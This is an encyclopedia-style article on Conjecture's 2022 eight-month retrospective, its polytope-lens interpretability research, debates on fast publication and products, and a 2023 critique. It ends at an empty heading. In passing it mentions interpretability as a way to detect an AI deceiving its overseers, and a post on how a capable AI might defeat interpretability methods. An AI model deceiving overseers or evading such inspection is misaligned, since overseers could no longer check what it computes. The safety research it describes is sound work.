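# Conjecture's eight-month retrospective of November 2022 and its verdict on its interpretability research

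## Conjecture's first eight months and the standard it judged them by

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in March 2022 as a for-profit company for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their makers intend. On 23 November, the three founders and a colleague, Chris Scammell, published *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022). They concluded that most of the company's work had brought no meaningful progress on alignment. Much of its research had gone into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a neural network performs from its weights and activations.

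### The company and its plans in April 2022

Leahy had helped found EleutherAI, and most of Conjecture's early staff came from there too. The EA Forum's entry on Conjecture describes EleutherAI as a decentralised collective of volunteers who build large language models and release them openly. According to the retrospective, Conjecture started with three founders and five employees, while Leahy (2024), in *2 Years*, remembered seven people in a cramped coworking space.

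In its launch announcement of 8 April, Conjecture (2022) named seven of its investors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, and Nat Friedman, who had run GitHub. The company raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, whereas most alignment groups relied on philanthropic grants. Leahy defended this choice in the comments on *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (Shimi, 2022), which invited questions over the weekend after the launch. He wrote that the founders had wanted roughly eight digits at once, while grant-makers preferred small and medium sums and attached more conditions than the venture capitalists did. The founders also kept control of the company. Leahy told a commenter under Conjecture's announcement that he held the only board seat and would have a triple vote if the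 board grew.

The announcement listed three initial research directions:

- **Scalable mechanistic interpretability.** The team would follow researchers such as Chris Olah and David Bau, but with less tracing of individual circuits (small groups of connected neurons) and more work on methods that carry over to models with many billions of parameters. Possible projects included locating and editing a fact inside a language model, and training one model to label the neurons of another.
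- **New frames for language models.** The company wanted to describe GPT-like models as simulators of many kinds of text-producing process, where earlier alignment theory had mostly imagined agents with goals.
- **History and philosophy of alignment.** Staff would map the field's competing approaches, translate between them and look for ideas that people had abandoned too early.

Conjecture gave two reasons for its interpretability work. The first was that the work would supply tools for carrying out alignment proposals on real networks. Many such proposals require someone to check what a system is computing, for instance whether it is deceiving its overseers, and nobody can do that reliably from its outputs alone. The second was that looking inside networks might turn abstract questions about alignment into concrete ones.

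Both reasons depend on the tools remaining useful after the models they were developed on become outdated. In Shimi's question session, Charlie Steiner asked whether interpretability tools built in 2022 would extend to more general systems that handle several kinds of input and act in the real world. Leahy answered that he expected so, but that explaining why might be dangerous and he wanted an internal review before he shared more. Another reader later asked how the review had gone, but nobody replied in the thread, so outsiders had to take it on trust that the tools would extend to such systems.

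Leahy also argued that the field needed more approaches, and Conjecture's founders thought that other people undervalued theirs. Some early reactions from alignment researchers had been quite positive, particularly to the interpretability plans. The company would also train its own models, so that staff could hold experimental conditions fixed and watch how a model changes during training. But Leahy thought it almost guaranteed that some interpretability work would turn up dangerous knowledge, such as ways to train networks more efficiently, so the company would keep results private by default and decide case by case what to publish.

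### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A layer's activation vector is the list of its neurons' outputs for one particular input.

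A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents internally, such as "dog nose" or "comma in a list". Interpretability would be much easier if each neuron represented one feature, and neuroscience gave some reason to hope for this. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) recounts that for about a century, the dominant view in neuroscience was that one understands a brain through the responses of single neurons. This approach led researchers to cells in the frog's retina that respond to small moving patches and cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Researchers have also found artificial neurons that each respond to one feature.

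Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Black and colleagues show the result for one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers have long used as a test subject. Its top images are a mixture of dog noses and metal poles, with perhaps some boats, so the neuron's firing is not enough to tell whether a picture contains a dog. A neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, but also to adjectives such as "small" and "tired" and to some prepositions.

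One response is to study directions instead of single neurons. A direction is a linear combination of neurons, say 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of another, and it can represent a feature that no single neuron represents cleanly. Researchers have often found such directions. On this view, the direction of the activation vector encodes what the network has detected, and its length encodes roughly how strongly.

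Directions run into trouble when there are too many features. Suppose a layer has n neurons and represents m features, and give feature i a direction fᵢ of length 1 and a strength xᵢ. The activation vector is then the sum of all the xᵢfᵢ. To read off feature j, one takes the dot product of that vector with fⱼ, which gives

xⱼ + Σ xᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ), summed over every i other than j.

The first term is the desired answer, and the rest is interference from other features. If m is no larger than n, the directions can all be at right angles, which makes every dot product in the sum zero and removes the interference. This is impossible when m is larger than n. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap, despite the interference this causes.

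A small example shows how a network could represent more features than it has neurons. Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair a dot product of −½. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU with no bias sets the two negative readings to zero, leaving only the correct one. When the first two features are both present at strength 1, each has a reading of ½ instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well as long as the features seldom occur together.

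Later layers can also combine the outputs of ambiguous neurons. Black and colleagues give the example of one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If both are active, a neuron in a later layer can detect a car, because car wheels are the only thing both respond to. The network can use this code, but a person who inspects it one neuron or one direction at a time will misread it. Conjecture's interpretability team worked on this problem and proposed a different unit of description, the polytope.

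### The standard and the verdict

Leahy and colleagues said they wrote the retrospective "to calibrate ourselves". They did not want Conjecture to appear to be making progress on alignment if it was not, and they hoped that publishing their efforts and mistakes would bring useful criticism.

Conjecture counted as progress only a result that would make an informed onlooker say "woah, that really works", which is not how research organisations usually account for themselves. It noted that progress is easy to measure by effort, especially after the hardest eight months of work many of its staff had known, but that "reality does not grade on a curve". It believed that very powerful AI might be close, and that alignment research had to move much faster than ordinary science to be ready for it. Leahy had said that summer that even a 30 percent chance of such systems within five years was enough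 to plan around.

The four authors wrote that, by that standard, most of the company's efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". The research had produced no new method that makes networks more interpretable. It had not resolved outer alignment (whether the objective used in training captures what people want) or inner alignment (whether the trained system pursues that objective). The company's attempts at coordination had not slowed AI capabilities relative to safety. The authors also judged that their efforts "haven't cut it" in terms of p(Doom), the field's half-joking name for one's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. They did not call the work useless, because it had taught them where they had gone wrong.

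This test is demanding but rather loose. It has no threshold and relies on people recognising a striking result. Conjecture offered something more definite only for interpretability. The test also excludes work such as tools, training courses and good explanations, however well done, even though they may help somebody else solve the problem later. Conjecture acknowledged that its reflections might look too critical because it was using a different standard from other people. The verdict is therefore little guide to whether the work was good for an eight-month-old group. To judge that, readers have to look at the individual pieces of work.

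### Judgements on the work outside interpretability

Two of the company's successes did not meet this standard. Its engineers had built their own systems for running large language models and for interpretability experiments. Leahy and colleagues rated these as comparable to those of many large industry laboratories and better in some respects, but gave no figures for the comparison. They classed the infrastructure as "only instrumental" because it made research and product development faster but was not itself research progress.

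Conjecture had also become the fiscal sponsor of two training programmes, letting them use its legal and financial infrastructure. These were the London cohort of SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced mentors, and ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills that alignment research needs. The retrospective called this "a bright spot" and reported serious interest in a larger London scene, but it again treated bringing people into the field as a means to an end.

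The work on language models had a different weakness. Its best-known product was *Simulators*, an essay published on 2 September 2022 under the pseudonym janus. As Astral Codex Ten summarizes the essay, GPT is none of the types of AI whose safety earlier theorists had debated, such as an "oracle" that answers a question and then waits for the next one. GPT is trained only to predict the next piece of text, and a good enough predictor can continue a text in the voice of any character. The model is the simulator and the characters are "simulacra". janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters to the things that obey them. A simulacrum may have goals and make plans, but the model would just as readily simulate a character who wants the opposite. Asking what GPT wants therefore confuses the predictor's objective with the aims of whichever character the prompt has called up.

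Leahy and colleagues thought that the essay had probably sharpened many readers' intuitions. But experienced alignment researchers already had their own intuitions about such models and did not find the framing helpful, and the whole line of work had moved much more slowly than the company expected. The retrospective does not name these researchers or say how many were asked, so it is hard to know how far to trust the judgement. Leahy and colleagues had more hope for later posts in the series, such as janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, about fine-tuned models that keep giving nearly the same answer. That post has the highest score, 284 points, in *Conjecture (org)*, LessWrong's listing of posts about the company, but popularity did not count under the retrospective's standard.

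The plan for a history and philosophy of alignment had meanwhile turned into an epistemology team under Shimi. The team wrote about why alignment is hard, why the field needs many approaches and how studying scientific method could help. Leahy and colleagues credited it with clarifying the company's own strategy and taking on questions that few others touched. But they considered comparison with others irrelevant, and judged that the work had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it". Shimi gave more weight to the neglect of these questions, citing it in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published the next day, as a reason to stop running the company's incubator and spend his time on epistemology.

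That incubator, Refine, is the one case where outsiders can check the verdict against a stated target. Shimi wanted it to produce alignment researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Of the five people in the pilot group, two went on to pursue their own research bets, though not radically different ones, and one was still building an agenda. The fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and the fifth felt the need for more training first. Shimi scored this as zero out of five. The programme did well by gentler measures. Its participants published about 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend it. He blamed the failure partly on recruitment, because he had advertised on effective-altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups and the applicants were alike in many ways. He had also come to doubt the target, writing that training new people to find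 new directions leaves the next generation with the hard question of what would actually solve alignment. Leahy and colleagues agreed with him that the pilot had worked better as field-building than as research, and the company planned no second group.

Conjecture's policy on dangerous information also missed part of its aim. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) uses "infohazard" to mean information that would speed up the arrival of very capable AI, such as code that trains networks faster. Staff had to label every project secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, and anyone who deliberately leaked information would be fired, including senior leaders. To support these rules, the company calculated that if each person independently keeps a secret with probability p, thirty people all keep it with probability p³⁰. That is 74 percent if each person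 is 99 percent reliable, and 21 percent if each is 95 percent reliable. Conjecture published the policy in July 2022 to hold itself to account, to help organisations trust one another with sensitive work, and to start a conversation that would lead to better policies. According to the retrospective, four months later many people had praised the policy, but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. Other developers kept releasing more capable models at the same pace.

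## What the interpretability team had produced and how the post judged it

The interpretability team's main result was the polytope paper, which Black and colleagues first published on the Alignment Forum on 23 September 2022. They proposed describing a network by the regions of activation space in which it behaves uniformly, instead of by its neurons or directions. The idea rests on a fact about ReLU neurons that deep learning theorists had known since at least 2010 but most interpretability researchers had not used.

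### How ReLU neurons divide activation space

With two inputs, the points where a ReLU neuron's weighted sum plus its bias equals zero form a straight line. With more inputs, they form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The weights determine its tilt, and the bias determines where it sits. The neuron is on for points on one side and off, with an output of zero, for points on the other.

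Several neurons together cut the same space into polytopes, which are convex regions with flat sides. Some of them extend to infinity. No neuron switches on or off inside a polytope, so the layer acts there as a single affine map, multiplying the input by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector.

A layer with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, might have two neurons, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Their boundary lines cross at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the plane into four polytopes. Black and colleagues name each polytope with a "spline code", a binary string with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

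| Point | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ − x₂ | Spline code | The layer's map throughout that polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 11 | (x₁ + x₂ − 1, x₁ − x₂) |
| (0, 2) | 1 | −2 | 10 | (x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0) |
| (0.5, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 01 | (0, x₁ − x₂) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 00 | (0, 0) |

Multiplying the point (0.5, 0) by four gives (2, 0), which lies in the same direction from the origin, but the first neuron switches on and the code changes from 01 to 11. The layer's output changes from (0, 0.5) to (1, 2), which points in a different direction. A purely linear layer would have output (0, 2), four times the original. A later neuron that takes the first coordinate as input now receives 1 instead of 0.

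Black and colleagues objected to treating directions as the basic unit because scaling up an activation, which leaves its direction unchanged, can change what later layers detect. This should never happen if the direction carries the meaning and the length only the strength. When they scaled up the hidden activations that a picture of a cougar had caused in InceptionV1, the network began to classify it as a cheetah. They acknowledged that this was a small change of meaning, and that the new class was often, though not always, related to the old one.

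In a deeper network, the boundaries that later layers add bend where they meet the boundaries of earlier ones. A spline code that covers several layers also records an input's path through them. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so nobody could study them one at a time. But two polytopes that share a side have codes that differ in only one digit, and they usually have similar maps. Black and colleagues therefore used the Hamming distance, the number of digits that differ between two codes, as a rough measure of how differently a network treats two inputs. Their candidate for a feature was a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps.

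### Three predictions and their tests

Black and colleagues drew three predictions from this picture and tested them on InceptionV1 and GPT-2. They considered two supported and the third partly supported, though this somewhat overstates the evidence for the first prediction.

The prediction was that a direction with several meanings passes through several regions that each have only one. To find these regions, the team grouped activation vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clumps of points. Lee Sharkey, the paper's joint first author, explained on the forum that for GPT2-small they had sampled six tokens from each 1,024-token sequence and clustered the activations of all 3,072 neurons in a layer. Most clusters in both networks had a single recognisable meaning, such as one type of animal, strings of DNA or a particular emotional state.

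Clustering the spline codes also produced meaningful groups. One cluster in an early layer of GPT2-small contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. This is a little surprising, because a spline code leaves out how strongly each neuron fires. But each digit restricts the activation to one side of a boundary, and thousands of these restrictions leave only a small region.

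The clusters are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the researchers labelled them by reading examples and the paper gives no count of how many were clean. One label is "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)". A forum reader also thought it unsurprising that a network places similar inputs close together. This reader would have seen a single direction running through several clusters with different meanings as strong evidence.

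The team had run a test close to this one on the fourth layer of GPT2-small. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations as sums of a few directions, here 64, with no negative weights. They then checked which clusters of spline codes lay closest to each direction. The directions were largely monosemantic, with one meaning each, although single neurons were still highly polysemantic. On a strong version of the polytope view, the directions might instead have changed meaning as they crossed polytope boundaries. The same procedure found monosemantic directions in InceptionV1.

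The second prediction was that polytope boundaries reflect differences in meaning, so more of them should lie between a dog and a car than between two dogs. Images of different classes also cause activations that are further apart, which would make a simple count misleading. The team therefore measured the density of boundaries by dividing the Hamming distance between two spline codes by the straight-line distance between the two activation vectors.

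In InceptionV1 this density was lower within classes than between them (t = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). An untrained network did not show the difference, so training had probably produced it. Black and colleagues called the difference small, though it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference grew in layers closer to the output. They had expected this because early layers represent lines and curves, which two pictures of dogs need not share, while later layers represent fur and faces, which they do.

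The prediction about scaling was the most ambitious, because researchers could have used it to judge how far to trust a direction's meaning. Black and colleagues expected a scaled activation to change class where it crossed a dense band of boundaries. They found a dense shell of boundaries around the origin in every direction they tried, including random ones, and no such shell in untrained networks. But the shell lay about halfway between the origin and the original activation, so an activation crossed it when scaled down. As they scaled an activation up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the network's classification often changed.

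"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" suggests that a large activation may move a long way even when the map changes only slightly. It concludes that the boundaries seem to mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. Because the cougar became a cheetah when its activation grew, the polytope view does not explain the example that the paper uses to motivate it.

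### Doubts about the costs and the objection from LayerNorm

Black and colleagues asked in the paper whether the polytope view's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and answered "we're not sure". The view replaces directions that mean the same thing everywhere with directions that are valid only locally. If networks represent most things linearly, researchers gain little from the change. They thought superposition made this less likely, because networks seem to rely on their nonlinear functions to suppress interference between features.

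The theory also did not fully fit language models. The mathematics is exact only for functions made of straight pieces, like the ReLU. GPT-2 uses a smooth alternative called GELU, which blurs the boundaries between polytopes. It also has attention layers, which multiply activations from different positions in the text, and the paper left open how to define polytopes for these layers.

In the forum comments, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda raised a further objection based on LayerNorm, a step GPT-2 applies before each attention layer and each feed-forward layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and then divides by their standard deviation. A vector and four times that vector therefore come out the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This rescaling is harmless if a feature is a direction, but if a feature is a polytope,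 it may move the activation into a different one. The size of the rescaling also depends on all the features present, which makes it hard for the network to control. Nanda suggested that this should strongly favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes.

Sharkey replied that this seemed reasonable and that the team had not thought much about LayerNorm. He added that meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes can coexist. If every boundary passes through the origin, scaling an activation never takes it across one, and polytopes are then essentially directions. In the two-neuron example, the boundary x₁ = x₂ passes through the origin, so the code changed only because of the other neuron, which has a bias of −1. Sharkey still thought an explanation would have to account for the nonlinear functions somewhere.

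Nanda answered that the direction view had never treated networks as perfectly linear. Researchers look for meaningful directions before and after a nonlinear step, then have to explain how the network gets from one set to the other. He also pointed out that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random weights. Evidence that polytopes are a good unit for interpretation therefore has to come from the experiments rather than the mathematics.

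Nanda's objection removes much, but not all, of the support for the scaling argument in language models. LayerNorm cancels a change in the length of the whole vector, but if one feature grows stronger while the others stay the same, the vector's direction also changes, and it may still cross a polytope boundary. Noa Nabeshima suggested in the same thread that some GPT-2 models might use one very large direction to preserve information about scale through LayerNorm. The team ran its scaling experiments on InceptionV1, which has no LayerNorm, so the results cannot show how much any of this matters in GPT-2. A later Conjecture post, *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, called both directions and polytopes unhelpful for understanding normalisation, which preserves a vector's direction but bends the flat boundaries of polytopes.

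### The verdict and the test of affordances

Leahy and colleagues credited the polytope work with "a new perspective on neural network representations", but they judged that it had negligible practical use at the time and no clear implications for how to interpret a network. They considered the clearest sign of progress in interpretability to be a new affordance, meaning something concrete that a result lets people do for the first time. They allowed that polytopes might bring future affordances closer.

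The paper and the discussion under it support this judgement. Black and colleagues conceded that polytopes did not yet let anyone break down a network's representations into features that make sense independently. One forum reader asked how the theory would combine the feature "this photo was taken on a sunny day" with a picture of a duck. If features are directions, one can add the two vectors, but clustering assigns each activation to a single group, so a duck in sunshine may get a group of its own. Sharkey agreed that researchers would have to answer this question before polytopes could be really useful. He proposed looking for directions among the spline codes, but strongly expected that these directions would interact and that simple addition would not always work.

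Work on neurons and directions had already met the standard at least once. Nick Cammarata and colleagues had worked out how InceptionV1 detects curves, built curve detectors by hand and replaced the network's own detectors with them, with very little loss of performance. This fully qualifies as an affordance, and nobody had done anything similar with polytopes. The criterion is useful in a case like this one, where correct mathematics and a p-value with 45 zeros after the decimal point can easily be mistaken for progress.

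The affordance test is less suited to early research. Leahy and colleagues applied it only two months after the paper appeared, and some results matter mainly because they change what other people try next. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), which came out a week before the retrospective, gives an example from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers had recently studied superposition in very small networks. They had not provided a way to read the features of a large model, so their work would probably have done badly on the test as well. Yet Conjecture thought they had made a compelling case that superposition is real, and several organisations were pursuing the solutions they had outlined.

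The polytope paper contains a smaller step of this kind. Black and colleagues noted that clustering describes each activation with exactly one entry from a long list of directions, and that a better method would allow several at once. Sparse autoencoders do this, and the same team published work on them within weeks. The criterion also leaves it unclear whether a warning counts as an affordance. Learning that a direction may change its meaning with scale can lead a researcher to make a modest but concrete change in practice by checking the direction at several strengths.

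In their retrospective, Leahy and colleagues judged the paper more favourably in one respect than the evidence allows. They reported that polytopes were less polysemantic than neurons. This is true, but directions are a more demanding comparison, and those the team found by matrix factorisation were also largely monosemantic. The experiments therefore do not show that polytopes improve on directions, the best existing alternative. This is a better reason for a cautious verdict than the lack of practical use, because it does not depend on how young the work was.

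### The team's other publications

The team had also written a post about the possibility that a capable AI might defeat interpretability methods even if research on them went well. Leahy and colleagues thought this post treated the problem more thoroughly than earlier, scattered discussions, but criticised it, as they did the polytope paper, for addressing conceptual rather than technical problems.

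*Current themes* had a different purpose. It summarises discussions among researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and Conjecture, along with some independent researchers, and Conjecture presented it as neither a review of past work nor a research agenda. It lists three strategies against superposition:

- build models that do not have it;
- find a long list of directions, only a few of them active at any time, that accounts for a model's activations;
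- change the model so that such a list is easier to find.

If one of these worked, researchers could list every feature in a network and check that none of them breaks a given rule. Researchers at Anthropic called this goal "enumerative safety".

The overview also warns that interpretability researchers had been blaming superposition for too many of their difficulties. Another obstacle it names is the concern behind the polytope paper, that a network may give different meanings to activations with similar directions but different lengths. Someone who examined only the linear representations of a capable model might then wrongly conclude that it was safe. Automation was another concern. A model's labels for polysemantic neurons will be as mixed as the neurons themselves, so automating the work does not remove the need for a better unit of description.

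Conjecture's practical recommendations included choosing a few transformers for the whole field to study, since biologists learn a great deal by studying the same few species, such as fruit flies and mice. These models should be openly available, with several versions trained from different random starting points and copies saved throughout training. Leahy and colleagues mentioned the overview only in a parenthesis, as an attempt to create common knowledge in the field, and did not assess it.

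## The mistakes admitted, the changes announced and how readers answered

Conjecture's leaders also criticized how the company had worked. In their view, the interpretability team had spent too long polishing the polytope paper and revising it in response to feedback, and the work behind *Simulators* had taken months and led to one main output. Leahy and colleagues thought short research sprints would have been a better use of the time, if each had aimed to find new evidence or settle a disagreement among alignment researchers.

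Conjecture gave two reasons for the excess polish. It had overestimated how much this would help it raise money, and its staff had not wanted to embarrass themselves, a motive it called "a bad policy".

### Faster research and rougher publication

Conjecture was replacing "deep dives" with what its leaders called OODA loops. The military strategist John Boyd coined the term for a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which a fighter pilot tries to complete faster than the opponent. In research, it means running a small experiment, looking at the result and choosing the next step straight away. The company would also publish sooner, still subject to its infohazard policy, and Leahy and colleagues warned readers to expect work that was "imperfect, sometimes even stupid".

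Conjecture reported that the change had already made every team more productive, and that the interpretability team had learned more in the past two months than in the previous six. This is thin evidence, because it rests on the staff's own impression of how much they had learned rather than on anything new they could do. The first six months also went partly to hiring and building infrastructure, so the later months would probably have gone better under any method.

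Conjecture also favoured publishing quickly because conversations with interpretability researchers had persuaded it that many of them had useful short experiments they had never published. Neel Nanda replied with an "extremely strong +1". He thought mechanistic interpretability was full of questions that he could probably each turn into a rough but mildly interesting blog post in a full day. He had lowered his bar for such posts, but still mostly put off writing them. He added that organisations outside academia have an advantage here, because an academic who shares partial results may lose the credit to a rival who finishes first.

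The alignment researcher Alex Flint was more doubtful. He called alignment research "a long slow slog" and thought the people who had made real progress had done so by staring at the problem for long periods. He asked how Conjecture decided what to work on in each two-week sprint. Nobody answered him in the Alignment Forum thread.

Nanda and Flint may both be right, because they had different kinds of research in mind. Nanda was describing a young empirical field where someone can run an experiment in a day and see whether it worked. Flint was describing the search for an insight that is "very very hard to see", where two weeks may pass before anyone can tell whether an idea is going anywhere. Nanda's description fits the interpretability team's work fairly well and the conceptual work on language models much less well, but Conjecture was making the same change in all its teams. Sprints let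 a team drop bad ideas before putting much work into them, but they also make it easy to drop good ideas that are slow to show results. Which happens more often depends largely on how the team chooses its topics and when it decides to stop, so Flint's question deserved an answer.

### Funders, products and Lemma Labs

Fundraising had held back research in two ways. Conjecture had prioritized the established funders of alignment work, which took much more of its senior staff's time than expected. Leahy and colleagues thought it worse that the company had spent a few months making its research easy for funders to follow and assess. This is a little surprising, since in April Leahy had defended choosing venture capital over grants.

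The leaders had concluded that alignment funders could not pay for ambitious growth, "even before factoring in recent events", presumably the collapse earlier that month of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of their investor Sam Bankman-Fried. They wished they had started on products earlier and concentrated more on venture capital. A new product team was already building demos, and the company was setting up a separate brand for them, Lemma Labs. It planned to test many products with outside users and see which caught on. Conjecture promised that this would not take resources away from research, and that it would not build models beyond the state of the art for the sake of its products.

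Ben Pace, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, feared that products might be "the beginning of the end", though he was not sure. He worried that a successful product would add to the hype about AI and show other companies how profitable machine learning can be. He could imagine an ethical version, in which Conjecture served a small market, did not advertise its product as machine learning, and made only the money it needed. He also worried that the company might need three to five years of focused effort to become clearly profitable, and would have lost its focus on alignment by then. He did not know what he would do in Conjecture's place if wealthy donors would not fund it.

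Conjecture's promises only partly address these worries. Staying behind the state of the art limits the models Conjecture trains, but it doesn't prevent a successful product from attracting competitors. Pace's ethical version is also hard to combine with venture capital, because venture investors usually want a company to grow as large as it can.

### Coordination and how frank it should be

The founders had set up Conjecture for technical research, and at first they doubted that coordinating with other organisations could achieve much. By November they were working on coordination directly, hoping to speed up alignment relative to capabilities. Leahy and colleagues had found that other alignment labs were keener to cooperate than they expected, and that alignment researchers argued in good faith and changed their minds, which made public debates look promising. Many machine learning experts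 had never heard strong technical arguments for working on alignment, and repeated conversations might persuade some of them. The leaders recognised that such conversations could also make someone more enthusiastic about building powerful AI.

Pace thought these efforts were "a bit misguided and harmful", based on the little he had seen. He had the impression that Conjecture wanted everybody to feel comfortable and safe from criticism, even for possibly ending civilisation. He was open to respectful cooperation, but only if each side could still speak honestly about the other.

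Nanda could not comment on Conjecture's own efforts, but he strongly disagreed with Pace's principle. He wrote that people whose actions look extremely dangerous to him may be acting sensibly from their own point of view, and that complete frankness can end cooperation that would have left both sides better off. He thought people could have clear beliefs without expressing all of them. His example was Leah Garcés, who works with chicken farmers to reduce factory farming and who, he imagined, is not always frank with them. He thought some people should work this way, but not that everyone had to.

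Nanda and Pace disagree less than it first appears. Nanda was quoting a version of Pace's comment that ruled out trading away the truth, "however costly it may be". In the edited comment, Pace argues only that people who suspect they alone can say what is going on must not trade away their ability to say it, because then nobody could. Nanda's view is compatible with this.

Conjecture tried out its idea of public debates at the end of 2022. According to *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions*, the company invited people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and several funders and alignment groups. Participants debated in writing for about two hours on a private channel, with a moderator where possible. The default topic was how hard alignment is. Participants could edit the transcript or veto its publication.

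An independent researcher and people from OpenAI, DeepMind and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) agreed to take part. Many others were very interested until they asked their employers, who would not let them state their positions publicly. OpenAI strongly advised its employee not to publish, so that debate stayed private. Conjecture then paused the project. It thought its standing in the field had been too low to attract enough participants.

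This outcome supports the leaders' good opinion of individual researchers more than their optimism about organisations. They had judged other labs by the workshops and feedback those labs provided, which were a much smaller concession than letting staff speak publicly about the dangers of their lab's work. The outcome also shows a limit to the diplomatic approach that Nanda defended, since many employers refused even though Conjecture had offered participants a veto.

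### One agenda and the general reception

Leahy and colleagues still believed in a broad portfolio of research bets, but with limited money they had decided to concentrate on a single unifying agenda. They were drafting a post on how mechanistic interpretability, language model research, epistemology and research tools would fit together. This narrowed their work only a little, since the first three were close to the research directions Conjecture had announced in April, and the leaders named nothing they would stop apart from the Refine incubator. None of the five comments on the Alignment Forum discussed the change. Cognitive emulation, the agenda Conjecture announced the following February, was a larger break with its earlier work.

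Readers responded well to the retrospective, which has 180 points from 110 votes and nine comments on LessWrong. Pace appreciated that the company distinguished between having "shipped things we like" and having made progress on alignment. He had worried that its work would be much worse, and put the result at about the 88th percentile of the outcomes he had expected. Nanda praised the post's candour and broadly agreed with it, adding that he did not think Conjecture had done anything to "cut at the hard core of alignment". He was judging the company against the size of the problem, as its leaders had asked.

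Another reader then asked for examples of work that had cut at the core. The request was fair, since neither Nanda nor Conjecture had given any. If hardly any research in the field passes that test, failing it reveals little about Conjecture in particular.

### The critique of June 2023

On 12 June 2023, two anonymous critics writing as Omega published a much longer assessment, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. It was the second in a series about safety organisations that had received more than $10 million a year. One critic was a technical AI safety researcher with over four years' experience, and the other had no technical role. They considered most of Conjecture's public research low quality. They wrote that its smaller posts, even combined, would at best make a workshop paper, which is held to a much lower standard than a paper at a main machine learning conference.

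The critics gave Conjecture credit for acknowledging several mistakes, such as spending too long on *Simulators*, but thought the retrospective had left out an important one, a lack of rigour. In their view, Conjecture's researchers often failed to state their assumptions or how confident they were in their posts, and the evidence seemed cherry-picked. The critics suggested internal peer review and a standard checklist for reproducible machine learning research. They also disagreed with the company's regret that it had "overinvested in legibility and polish", because they had found many of its posts difficult to understand and evaluate.

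Both judgements can be correct, because Conjecture's leaders were considering the time they had spent, while the critics were considering what readers could do with the result. Months of revision can make an argument read better without adding the figures another researcher needs to check it. The polytope paper, for example, omits the number of clean clusters.

The remedies are harder to reconcile. Conjecture had promised to publish rougher work more often, while the critics thought it already published too readily and so lowered the field's standards. Even in a rough post, the authors could meet some of the critics' demands with little effort by explaining how they chose their examples and how sure they are of each claim.

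The critics also questioned Conjecture's growth and its work on products, both of which the leaders had presented as progress. The retrospective had described a stronger, larger organisation and advertised more than nine further jobs. The critics thought Conjecture had grown too fast, reaching at least 22 people before it had promising results, and that its size would make it harder to change direction. One LessWrong reader defended the growth, arguing that staying just behind the state of the art takes a lot of engineering. The critics also estimated that about a third of the team was working on products. If a product succeeded, they argued, a competitor could copy it using a better model, and Conjecture would then have to train state-of-the-art models itself or pay a rival for access. This is a more specific version of Pace's fear, and it shows how commercial pressure might undermine the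 promise not to build beyond the state of the art.

The critique did much better on the EA Forum than on LessWrong, where upvotes and downvotes almost cancelled out, leaving it with 12 points from 121 votes. Several LessWrong readers accused the critics of lacking rigour themselves. One complained that they had not explained why the research was low quality, and that they had described an ending that *Simulators* does not have. In *Omega's Shortform*, the non-technical critic accepted that they should have explained why they were writing the series.

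A reader who had known some of the founders since the early days of EleutherAI and counted Leahy as a friend nevertheless supported the main criticism of the research. This reader thought that only a few posts, including the polytope paper, had reached the expected quality, and that people should require more rigour from Conjecture in future.

Conjecture's leadership called the critique a "hit piece" that attacked outdated strategies, and declined to answer it line by line. It agreed that the company's research output "has been weak" and pointed out that it had already written about this publicly. This was only a partial concession, because Conjecture had called the work weak in the retrospective for not bringing a solution to alignment closer, which can be true even if every experiment is careful. The critics thought that the evidence often did not support the claims, and Conjecture did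 not respond to that criticism.

### Judging hits-based research by its process or its output

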